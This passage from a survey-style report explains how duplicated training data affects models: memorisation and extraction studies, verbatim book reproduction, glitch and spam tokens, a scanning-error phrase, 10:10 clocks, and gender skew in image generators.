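Reweighting is an alternative to deleting copies. Wang and colleagues cite SoftDedup (2024), which keeps every document but gives common ones less weight in training.

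Controlled repetition also brings back some of the risks of duplication. Fang and colleagues warn that repeating or resampling documents can add to bias in a dataset, since any rule for choosing "good" text favours some sources and subjects over others. They studied only how repetition affects performance, and their benchmark scores, like those for FineWeb2's rehydration, do not measure how often a model recites the repeated documents.

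## Copied output in released models

Copied output is the most visible behaviour linked to duplication, because anyone who has the original text can compare the two. The cause is harder to establish. The training data may have contained many copies of the passage, the wording may be easy to guess, or the text may be so well known that other documents quote and discuss it.

### How researchers measure memorisation

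The usual test gives a model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it continues the passage word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if two conditions hold:

- the training data contains a k-token string p followed immediately by s
- the model produces exactly s when given p, taking the most probable token at every step

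Suppose a training document contains "My phone number is 555-6789". The number is extractable if the model outputs "555-6789" when given "My phone number is". In the experiments, the text the model had to reproduce was always 50 tokens long, or about 25 words.

The test can overstate memorisation, because a capable model can continue a list of consecutive numbers it has never seen. To estimate this error, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older family of models that OpenAI had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size, trained on the collection that the passages came from, completed 40%.

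The test can also miss memorised text, because a model may continue an opening with text from elsewhere in its training data. For passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data.

A more sensitive method measures the model's loss on a passage. If the loss is lower than it would have been without training on that passage, the model has retained some information from it, even if it cannot reproduce the text.

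### More copies, larger models and longer prompts

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. A random sample would contain few passages that appear many times in the training data, so the team grouped passages by number of copies, up to about 900, and drew 1,000 from each group. They repeated this for ten passage lengths.

Each doubling of the number of copies in the training data raised the share of extractable passages by a roughly constant number of percentage points. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share by 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised it, from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450 for the 6-billion-parameter model.

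These percentages are high because Carlini and colleagues deliberately over-represented copied text in the sample. In a random sample of the Pile, the largest model completed 7% of passages when given a 950-token prompt, compared with 2% for the largest GPT-2 model. They estimate that at least 1% of the Pile can be extracted from the 6-billion-parameter model but not from GPT-2.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted the copies of each 100-character sequence in the training data and measured how often models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generated it without a prompt. On average, a sequence with ten copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. It would have appeared only ten times as often if the models had reproduced text in proportion to its frequency. Sequences with a single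 copy hardly ever appeared.

If the relationship is a power law, these figures imply an exponent of about 3, so doubling the number of copies would multiply the output by about eight. Doubling the number of epochs only tripled the output at every level of duplication. Both changes double the number of times the model sees a sequence, but only extra copies increase the sequence's share of the data, which may explain part of the difference. The sequences that websites copy most may also be easier to memorise for other reasons.

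### Copied images

Image generators also reproduce training examples. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates a picture by removing noise step by step and was trained on 160 million images. They took the captions of the 350,000 images duplicated most often in the training set, generated 500 pictures for each, and looked for near-identical matches with the training data. They found 94 images that met a strict limit on pixel differences and 13 more by eye. The paper gives the total as 109, although these figures add up to 107. More than half of the copied images were photographs of a recognisable person.

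Most of the reproduced images had at least 100 near-copies in the training set. However, the search covered only heavily copied images, so it could not measure how often Stable Diffusion reproduces images with fewer copies. In a separate test of the 10,000 images least similar to the rest of the data, the model reproduced none.

Imagen, a larger model from Google, copied more. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 images with the most copies and 3 of the 500 most unusual images, each of which occurred only once in its training data. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes heavy duplication as apparently necessary for memorisation but not sufficient. However, Imagen memorised the three unusual images without duplication, which Nasr and colleagues attribute to its greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset.

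### Separating copies from fame and predictability

None of these studies controlled which texts had many copies. Carlini and colleagues found that this distorted their results for T5, a family of models that fill in missing words. The models reproduced passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than those with 159 to 196. The team read the passages and found that most in the first group were mainly blank space, which is easy to predict.

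In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by assigning the number of copies at random. They collected book passages, Wikipedia articles, biographies, chat logs and test questions, removed 7,540 documents from the training data that already matched one of these texts, and then inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. In the main experiment, they trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with and without the insertions. The inserted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, and the team found no loss of general ability.

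Memorisation rose with the number of inserted copies, which shows that duplication is a cause. It also became measurable with fewer copies in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one.

Memorisation depends on the size of the training set and the timing of the copies, as well as on their number. The same insertions had weaker effects on nearly every task when the training set had 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. When the team inserted all copies in the first quarter of training, the final 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them. When they inserted them in the last quarter, the model memorised more than one that received the copies throughout training. Models therefore forget copied text if later training does not repeat it.

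Fame itself had little effect on memorisation. Wei and colleagues compared passages from popular and unpopular books on Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright texts, measuring popularity by downloads. They expected models to memorise the popular books better because other web pages discuss them more. When equal numbers of copies were inserted into the training data, the 1-billion-parameter models showed no noticeable difference and the 8-billion-parameter models only a slight one. This suggests that famous text is easier to extract mainly because the training data contains more copies of it. Discussion on other pages might have a greater effect in larger models, and the results may not apply to whole books because the experiment used short passages.

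The number of copies a model needs to memorise a text depends on how memorisation is tested. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, memorisation was detectable from the loss at four copies, but the model did not continue passages word for word until there were 16. With 16 copies of a biography, the same model could supply a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt included most of the other details, but it did much worse if the prompt gave only the person's name.

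A single copy of the test questions in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on some benchmarks, but the models hardly improved on unseen questions of the same kind. On WinoGrande, a set of sentence-completion puzzles, they did worse on memorised puzzles in a new format than on puzzles they had never seen.

### What a near-duplicate is worth

The copy counts so far cover only exact copies, but near-duplicates also contribute to memorisation. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted 100-token passages in books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They measured how well the model's loss separated planted passages from similar unseen ones. The score is the probability that a random planted passage looks more familiar than a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. One copy gave a score of 0.59 and ten exact copies gave 0.90. When the team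 changed four tokens in nine of the ten copies, the score was still 0.87.

The same researchers turned this comparison into a general measure in *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026). They calculated how many exact copies would produce the same score as a set of altered ones, and from that the value of a single altered copy. A value of 1 means the altered copy strengthens memorisation as much as an exact copy, and 0 means it has no effect. The table gives results for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters.

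| Change to each 100-token copy | Value compared with an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between runs of 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | about 0.53 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

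Three other models gave similar results for replaced tokens. With 10 tokens replaced, the values for all four models were between 0.60 and 0.65.

Shared wording strengthened memorisation more than shared meaning did. A copy with 15 random tokens, many of which would make no sense in context, had a stronger effect than a fluent paraphrase. The most effective paraphrases were also those that shared the most words with the original. Shilov and colleagues caution that they continued training fairly small models instead of training large ones from scratch. Kazdan and colleagues found that translations act more like copies as models become more capable, so the relative effects of wording and meaning may differ in larger models.

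Rewording a document can make a model less likely to recite it, but the model can still learn the private information it contains. When Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies, the models could still supply personal details. At high copy counts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying these details from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies.

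Near-duplicates also complicate the earlier measurements. The 2024 study found that almost 30% of repeated passages in the Pile had at least one near-duplicate with four or fewer tokens changed, and 10% had as many near-duplicates as exact copies. If each near-duplicate counts as 0.8 of an exact copy, the highest value in the 2026 study, a passage with ten of each would behave like one with 18 exact copies, but Carlini and colleagues would have counted ten. Their curves still describe well what the models reproduced, but memorisation may take more copies than the curves indicate.

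### Whole books

The tests above use short continuations, but recent studies have looked for much longer ones. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with public parameters on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised some books entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the first few words, it could reproduce almost the whole novel.

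Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, but *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports long copied passages from four of them. The longest near-verbatim blocks from the same Harry Potter book were 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 from Grok 3 and 821 from GPT-4.1. These models date from the first half of 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. The models reproduced much less of *A Game of Thrones*. Grok 3's near-verbatim output was about 3,700 words, or 1.3% of the book. The rest of the generated text often repeated plot elements, themes and character names without copying the wording.

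The contrast between books fits the evidence on duplication. A bestseller may appear on the web many times, in unauthorised copies and long quotations, and the *Hubble* experiment suggests that such copies matter more than fame itself. But outsiders cannot count the copies in these models' training data, so the link remains an inference. Wei and colleagues put Llama 3's training data at 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as much as in their largest run. That much other text should have reduced memorisation of any one book, but the 70-billion-parameter model's greater size, a large number of copies, or both probably outweighed that effect.

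The differences between chatbots are even harder to explain. GPT-4.1 may have produced shorter blocks because it had stored less of the book, or because OpenAI was better at stopping it from repeating what it had stored.

### OpenAI's explanation

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles in training. According to Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, the newspaper's evidence included a 127-page exhibit in which GPT-4 reproduced large parts of articles after being given their opening sentences. OpenAI (2024) responded publicly in January, calling regurgitation a "rare bug" and saying that memorisation is more common when content appears more than once in the training data, for example because pieces of it are on many websites. It added that the articles seemed to be years old and to have spread to several other sites, and that the newspaper's prompts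 often contained long excerpts.

The experiments strongly support the general claim about repeated content. It is uncertain whether repetition explains the copying of these particular articles, because OpenAI has not published the training data or the number of copies of each article.

Whether copying is "rare" depends on how one measures it. Kandpal and colleagues found that about one in 1,000 of the 100-character stretches in freely generated text was a copy, so an ordinary user of those models would seldom notice one. Copying was common when a passage appeared many times in the training data and the prompt was long. These models were much smaller than GPT-4, and OpenAI says it also takes measures to limit regurgitation in its products.

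Prompt length is a weaker defence. Carlini and colleagues confirmed that longer prompts bring out more memorised text, which helps explain why users seldom see it by accident. But GPT-2 completed few of the same passages from the same prompts, so GPT-Neo had learned most of the copied text in training. The Llama result also shows that long prompts are not always necessary.

OpenAI also argued that no single source, including The New York Times, matters much to what its models learn. Even if that is true, the models can still memorise the articles. In the *Hubble* experiment, the inserted texts were too small a part of the data to change the models' general ability, but the models memorised many of them. Calling regurgitation a "bug" is also slightly misleading. It is unintended, but training rewards a model for predicting each copy of a text more accurately, and the most accurate prediction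 is to recite the text.

### What deduplication leaves behind

Deduplication greatly reduces copied output, but the size of the reduction depends on the test. Lee and colleagues reported a roughly tenfold drop. Kandpal and colleagues tested two of the same models by generating a million texts from each. The model trained on the original C4 data produced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character sequences from its training set, about 21 times as many as the 68,090 from the model trained without repeated passages.

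The improvement was smaller when Carlini and colleagues gave the models prompts. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, deduplication lowered the share that the model could complete from 3.6% to 1.2%. It helped with passages that had up to about 100 copies, but not with more common ones. The team suspects that deduplication tools miss some versions of the most common passages.

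Meta's 66-billion-parameter OPT model could complete a smaller share of passages from the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. Meta had deduplicated OPT's training data, which overlaps with the Pile, but it had also removed parts of the Pile and added other sources, so deduplication may not be the only reason for the difference.

Shilov and colleagues looked for near-duplicates that remained in SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens, after its makers had removed near-duplicate documents. More than 700,000 sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times. For 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, the team found an average of around 4,000 further versions per sequence that differed by no more than 14 token edits. Many came from templates, such as the one used for Wikipedia's articles on French communes. If each of these versions is worth at least 0.6 of an exact copy, as the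 experiments suggest, together they add the equivalent of at least 2,400 exact copies.

Removing every repeated run of 50 tokens would help, but about 2,500 versions within 20 edits of each sequence would remain. These estimates come from a scan of 5% of the dataset and apply to unusually common sequences. A shorter limit, such as 20 tokens, would catch more versions but could also cut useful text out of the middle of documents. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* describes a related problem with exact matching. A model may complete a text word for word even when a search for overlapping runs would classify that text as absent from its training data.

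Even perfect deduplication would not stop models from memorising some examples that appear only once. Nasr and colleagues tested deduplication on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates, the number of training pictures they could recover fell only from 1,280 to 986. The comparison is approximate, because the first figure comes from 16 models, each trained on half the data. The team expects deduplication to work better on large web collections, where duplication and memorisation are more closely linked.

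Some pictures seem easier to memorise than others, though the reason is unknown. Nasr and colleagues also trained a GAN, an older type of image generator, which reproduced 361 CIFAR-10 pictures. Of these, 244 were among the 1,280 that the diffusion models had reproduced, whereas about ten would be expected by chance.

For text that deduplication misses, Wei and colleagues recommend training on a larger corpus and placing sensitive material early in training. Developers can use a larger corpus without finding the copies, but they need to know which texts are sensitive to place them early. The team tested early placement only on models with 1 billion parameters.

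## Odd behaviours traced back to the data

Some odd behaviours are harder to explain than copied text, such as a chatbot that answers "distribute" when a user asks it to repeat a username. People have traced several of these to accidents of data collection, though the evidence is stronger in some cases than in others.

### Usernames that ChatGPT could not repeat

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reported a set of strings that OpenAI's models seemed unable to repeat. ChatGPT turned "SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute" and "TheNitromeFan" into "182". A version of GPT-3 responded to other strings with evasions or insults, including "You're a jerk."

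Rumbelow and Watkins came across a few strange strings by chance while sorting a language model's embeddings, one for each token in its vocabulary, into clusters. The same strings kept appearing when they looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. They then asked GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and rechecked the failures with ChatGPT, which left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were only word fragments, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". The other 133 or so became known as glitch tokens.

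The explanation starts with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a separate and smaller sample of text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) describe the most common method, byte-pair encoding:

- The program starts with single bytes, which are roughly single characters.
- It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the sample.
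- It merges the most frequent pair into a new token and adds that token to the vocabulary.
- It repeats the last two steps until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words remain in pieces. But the method for choosing tokens counts how often a string occurs, not how many sources it comes from, so a string can get its own token by recurring many times in one place. GPT-2's vocabulary includes the garbled characters "ÃÂ" in runs of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 repetitions. *Glitch token catalog* reports a search of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, that found the longer runs on only one website, in a few old comments with more than 600,000 of these characters.

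The usernames came from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per post. Willison notes in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior* that one member, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts. The shortened name "davidjl" is also a glitch token. A reader commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* found several of the names in the code of a program that updates the forum's leaderboard. The tokenizer's sample may therefore have contained the posts, the leaderboard or the program's files.

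Repetition normally gives text more weight in training, but here the repeated text was in the tokenizer's data and largely missing from the model's. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that OpenAI selected the model's training text more carefully than the tokenizer's, which would have excluded forum counting threads and game logs. The tokens formed from the repeated text stayed in the vocabulary, but the model had almost no examples of them.

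A token that never occurs in the training text is affected as both input and output. In most models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text. An unseen token's embedding therefore stays near its random starting value or shrinks towards zero under weight decay, and carries almost no information. On the output side, every training step lowers the scores of tokens that did not come next, which always include the unseen token. A user who asks the model to repeat such a token is giving it a meaningless input and asking for an output that training has suppressed.

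Land and Bartolo tested this explanation on models with public parameters. For OLMo, an earlier model in the Olmo series, they could count how often each token occurred in training, and the embeddings of rarely seen tokens had the expected abnormalities. They also measured how many suspicious tokens each model failed to produce even when the prompt made them the obvious answer. Three models with nearly the same tokenizer, built from the Pile, make a useful comparison:

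| Model | Main training data | Failures among 993 suspicious tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | the Pile | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | the Pile | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | a different collection | 178 |

The models differ in other ways too, but a mismatch between the two datasets should produce this pattern. More direct evidence comes from StarCoder2, a code model whose developers published the tokenizer's data. Land and Bartolo traced several of its long glitch tokens to a single document, which repeated a string of dummy text to show how long a Java variable name can be.

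The evidence on the Reddit names is less complete. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* lists no occurrences of "SolidGoldMagikarp" or "TheNitromeFan" in OpenWebText, which fits the explanation, but OpenWebText only approximates the data OpenAI used. Land and Bartolo's strict test confirmed "SolidGoldMagikarp" as a glitch token in GPT-J, another developer's model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2. Rarity also does not explain every glitch, since the token ".[" caused glitches although it occurred in 20,604 of the 20,610 files in OpenWebText. *Glitch token catalog* suggests that a model also learns to ignore tokens that give little information about what follows.

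The original examples have mostly disappeared. Rumbelow and Watkins noted an apparent fix to ChatGPT within days of their report, and later OpenAI models use other tokenizers. But each new tokenizer can introduce its own glitch tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes how DeepSeek's models responded to the token " Nameeee" as if it were emoji or a mathematical expression. These tests do not cover 2026 models.

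### Spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new tokenizer of about 200,000 tokens, meant to process languages other than English more efficiently. The next day, Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, listed its 100 longest Chinese tokens. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three were common enough for everyday conversation, and the rest came from gambling and pornography. Spammers insert such phrases into unrelated pages so that search engines will list their sites, and a dataset that includes those pages also includes the phrases.

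In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a panel of six experts label the tokens with more than two Chinese characters. They classed 773 as polluted, including 459 related to gambling and 219 to adult content. The paper gives this as 46.6% of the long Chinese tokens, which implies a total of about 1,660. Elsewhere it puts the total above 3,500, which would make the share about 22%. The polluted category is also broad, since it includes ordinary phrases such as "watch online".

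The team asked several models to repeat the polluted tokens and compared the results with those for normal Chinese tokens:

| Model | Normal tokens repeated correctly | Polluted tokens repeated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o4-mini | 92.6% | 36.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo uses an older tokenizer with none of these phrases in its vocabulary, so it processes each phrase as several shorter tokens. Its perfect score suggests that the long tokens, not the subject matter, cause the failures.

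It is less clear why the newer models learned so little about the phrases. Sander Land told MIT Technology Review that developers may filter spam out of the model's data but not the tokenizer's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the phrases remained in the first and largest stage of training but were absent from later stages. They note that a model given one spam phrase tends to produce another, as if it had seen them together. In mC4, a public multilingual web dataset, they found a news page that repeated one gambling phrase 67 times, mostly at its beginning and end. Neither explanation can be confirmed because OpenAI has not published its data, but both assume that the tokenizer's sample contained repeated spam.

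In August 2025, Zhang and colleagues noted that GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models had the same vocabulary. They reported repetition results only for earlier models, so it is unclear whether the failures continued into 2026.

### Vegetative electron microscopy

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonsense phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist, writing under a pseudonym, pointed out the term in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site for comments on scientific papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for research fraud, then found several more articles that used it.

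Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a faulty digital copy of a 1959 article. The article was printed in two columns, with "vegetative" in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read straight across the page would have joined them. ZME Science describes scanning errors in two papers from the 1950s, but adds that the phrase arose twice in completely different contexts, so the old scans may not account for every later use.

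Researchers at Queensland University of Technology then looked for the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in language models. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, call it a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce. Witzenberger told Freethink, in *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, that the problem begins with GPT-3 and does not occur in older models. The team concluded that the phrase probably reached GPT-3 through Common Crawl. That shared source could explain why Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced it.

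The scanning explanation is convincing because the printed page contains the words in the right places. How the phrase got into the models is less certain. GPT-3 had new training data, but it was also much larger than its predecessors, and larger models can memorise text from fewer copies. An older model could have trained on the phrase without memorising it. The number of copies in GPT-3's data is unknown, so it is unclear how much repetition contributed.

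Language models also cannot explain all the scientific papers that contain the phrase. At least one of the articles that the chemist and Magazinov first noticed was published before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, so people were already spreading the error without it. Each paper that repeated the phrase added another copy for later web crawls to collect. Ordinary deduplication would not remove these copies, because the three-word phrase is far shorter than the 50-token minimum that Lee and colleagues used and makes almost no difference to the similarity of two long articles.

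It is unclear whether 2026 models still produce the phrase. The web now contains articles explaining that the phrase is an error, so a newer model could have learned both the phrase and the correction.

### Clocks at ten past ten

Image generators often draw clocks and watches at 10:10. When Analytics India Magazine asked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 for an analogue clock at 6:30, both pictures showed 10:10. The magazine reports similar trouble with Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Ideogram 2.0.

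AI-generated images of clocks probably show 10:10 because watch advertisements do. Digital Camera World's *Why are AI-generated images of clocks always set to 10 past 10?* explains that hands at 10:10 don't cover twelve, three or six o'clock, the usual positions for a date window. The hands are also symmetrical and frame the maker's name. Photographers have therefore set thousands of different watches to the same time.

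These photographs show different watches, straps, backgrounds and lighting, and share only the position of the hands. Deduplication could therefore keep all of them and leave the skew in place, as with the portraits of different executives, though this skew doesn't involve groups of people. A working clock shows 10:10 for one minute in every 720, or 0.14% of the time, but most watch adverts show it.

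Two pictures are enough to suggest that DALL·E 3 is biased towards 10:10, but too few to estimate how often it makes the mistake. If the times had been random, the chance of both pictures falling within five minutes of 10:10 would have been about 1 in 4,300. Digital Camera World also shows clocks from Adobe Firefly, another image generator, that are not at 10:10, and describes its own account of the training data as a "layman's guess".

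Skewed photographs explain why a generator would favour 10:10, but they may not fully explain why it ignores a request for 6:30. Advert captions probably mention the watch's name more often than the time, which would leave the generator few examples linking "6:30" to a position of the hands. Clocks also seem difficult for AI models in general. IEEE Spectrum reports an experiment in which four models that process both text and pictures failed to read analogue clocks accurately. Training on 5,000 more images helped, but performance fell again on a new collection of clocks. A generator with the same weakness might produce the most common position of the hands because it cannot work out the requested one.

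The problem had not entirely disappeared by January 2026, when the blogger kayo-gh posted pictures from ChatGPT in *AI Can't Show You The Time* that failed to show the requested time. This was one person's test, and the wrong times were not necessarily 10:10.

### How often such accidents happen

A traced case can show that a type of accident occurs, especially when researchers can inspect the data, as they could with StarCoder2. Researchers can't use such cases to estimate how common the accident is, because people investigate strange-looking behaviour and seldom report the many prompts that produce nothing unusual.

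Estimating a rate requires a systematic search. Land and Bartolo checked the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each model they surveyed and typically confirmed between 5% and 50% of them, or about 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary. Most of these tokens are rare in ordinary text, so the share of users who encounter one is probably much smaller than this per-token rate. A comparable estimate for clocks would require requesting many randomly chosen times, and one for scanning errors would require a random sample of badly scanned phrases, including those that no model has repeated.

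## Gender skew in generated images

Training photographs can skew an image generator towards men or women even when no photograph is duplicated, as with the watch adverts. The evidence is more systematic than for clocks, because researchers have counted the men and women in millions of generated pictures and compared some of the counts with training data.

### How a generator learns the skew

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion make a picture by removing noise step by step. During training, a program adds noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. In the early steps of generation, a picture for the prompt "doctor" could still come to show a man or a woman, and the random starting noise largely determines which. If 70% of the training pictures captioned "doctor" show men, a model that has learned this distribution exactly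 will produce pictures of men from about 70% of its starting noise samples.

Most generators then exaggerate what they have learned through a technique called guidance, which makes pictures fit the prompt more closely. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the caption and one without it, and the program moves further in the direction of the difference. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, write this as

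s̃ = (1 + w) s(x | y) − w s(x)

Here x is the noisy picture, y is the caption, and w is the strength of the guidance. The term s is the slope of a log-probability, the direction in which the picture becomes more probable. Multiplying the slope by 1 + w raises the probability to that power, and subtracting w s(x) divides it by a power of the picture's overall probability. If guidance affects everything else in the pictures equally for both genders, the odds of getting a man become

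guided odds = (odds for the caption)^(1 + w) / (odds in the whole dataset)^w

With w = 1 and equal numbers of men and women in the whole dataset, this squares the odds. For "doctor", odds of 70 to 30 become 4,900 to 900, so 84.5% of the pictures show men. The rise from 70% to 84.5% is called bias amplification. At w = 3, the share is 96.7%. Real samplers apply guidance separately at every noise level, so they follow the formula only roughly.

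The result also depends on the dataset's overall gender mix, because guidance pushes each word away from the dataset average, which need not be an even split. If the dataset contains six men for every five women, guidance with w = 1 raises the share of men among doctors to 81.9% and lowers it to 45.5% for a word whose pictures in the dataset show equal numbers of men and women.

### Counting people in generated pictures

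*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest counts of gender in generated images. It used 3,217 prompts meant to be gender-neutral: 1,405 about everyday activities, 737 about places, 500 about objects and 575 about occupations. Two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion each made 200 pictures per prompt, 40 for each of five opening phrases such as "a person" and "a colleague".

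One program then located the people in each picture, and another classified their apparent gender from a cropped image to reduce the influence of the surroundings. The second program matched human labels on 228 of 229 test photographs. The team discarded pictures with no person, no recognisable gender, or both men and women, which left 2,293,295 of the original 3,217,000. If a model had fewer than 100 usable pictures for a prompt, they also excluded that model's results for the prompt.

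The models drew more men than women overall, and the skew depended strongly on the subject:

| Kind of prompt | Groups with many women | Groups with few women |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | baby care 88%, crafting 85% | football 2%, mowing 3% |
| Places | school 68%, childcare 60% | car-related places 7%, baseball grounds 7% |
| Objects | underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | vehicles 26%, metal objects 21% |
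| Occupations | nursing 96%, veterinary jobs 90% | construction 1%, installers about 0% |

Occupations gave the most extreme results, and most jobs produced almost only men. Objects were much more balanced, most often producing about 40% women. Most earlier studies of gender in generated images had looked only at occupations, so their figures overstate the skew in other kinds of picture. But scenes that are not about a particular job are also skewed. Women appeared in 68% of laundry pictures and in 24% of those about money in general.

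The five models largely produced images of women for the same prompts, and the larger models were not noticeably less skewed. Similar web data could explain this overlap, but the team did not examine the models' training data. A few prompts were less neutral than intended. For example, one group of activities contained the word "son", and its images were about 98% male.

Not every generator leans towards men. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) generated 50 pictures for each of 30 professions. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 produced more women than men for 28 of the 30. For "CEO", 78% of its pictures showed women, while 98% of those from Meta's Emu and all of those from Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade showed men.

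Prompt rewriting is the likely reason. OpenAI's API returns the prompt the system used, and Hammad and Sowah found that the system had always rewritten theirs. In one case, "A Doctor" became a long description of a South Asian woman in a clinic. The rewriting continued even when they added an instruction to leave the prompt alone. They did not test DALL·E 3 without rewriting, so its training data or other settings may also have contributed.

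The language of the prompt can also change the gender skew. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) used nouns whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype, such as the French "une sentinelle", a feminine word for a guard. They generated 28,800 images with DALL·E 3, Ideogram 3 and Flux 1.1 Pro. For grammatically masculine words with stereotypically feminine meanings, 73% of the people shown were men, compared with 22% for the same concepts in English. Feminine words had a weaker effect, raising the share of women from 28% to 38%. The articles and adjectives in the prompts also changed to match each noun, so these figures reflect the gender marking of the whole phrase, not just the noun. An English-only test can therefore give a poor estimate of the skew that French or German users encounter.

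These counts depend on a program that judges gender, and some programs do this badly. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, had two people label 6,000 pictures from three models. All three models skewed towards men, so software error does not fully explain the skew. But in about 12% of the pictures, the annotators could not determine the gender, usually because the picture showed no face, no person or several people. Programs that assigned a gender anyway distorted the results. One program that kept only confident judgements also discarded 80.9% of the clear pictures and overstated one model's bias by 26.95%. Checking first for a single visible face reduced the error to about 1%.

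### How much the training data explains

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for bias amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by comparing its pictures with its training set, LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation, then generated 500 pictures with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer".

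If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, their measure of amplification is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

For engineers, T was 25 and G was 10, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. A averaged 12.57 points across all occupations and prompts, excluding occupations where the skew switched from one gender to the other.

Much of this apparent amplification arises because people tend to mention gender in captions when it is unexpected. Captions in the training data stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. In a dataset with pictures of 50 female and 150 male mechanics, those rates would leave 16 women and 105 men with captions that omit gender. Women would make up about 13% of that group, compared with 25% of the whole dataset. The prompt "mechanic" also omits gender, so a model that faithfully reproduced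 its data would draw about 13% women, which would look like amplification if compared with the 25%.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were closer to the prompts. They also reversed the approach and used the training captions themselves as prompts:

| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Short prompts, all captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
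| Short prompts, captions that state no gender | 8.66 |
| Short prompts, captions with the most similar wording | 6.76 |
| Short prompts, both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions as prompts, those that state no gender | 2.05 |
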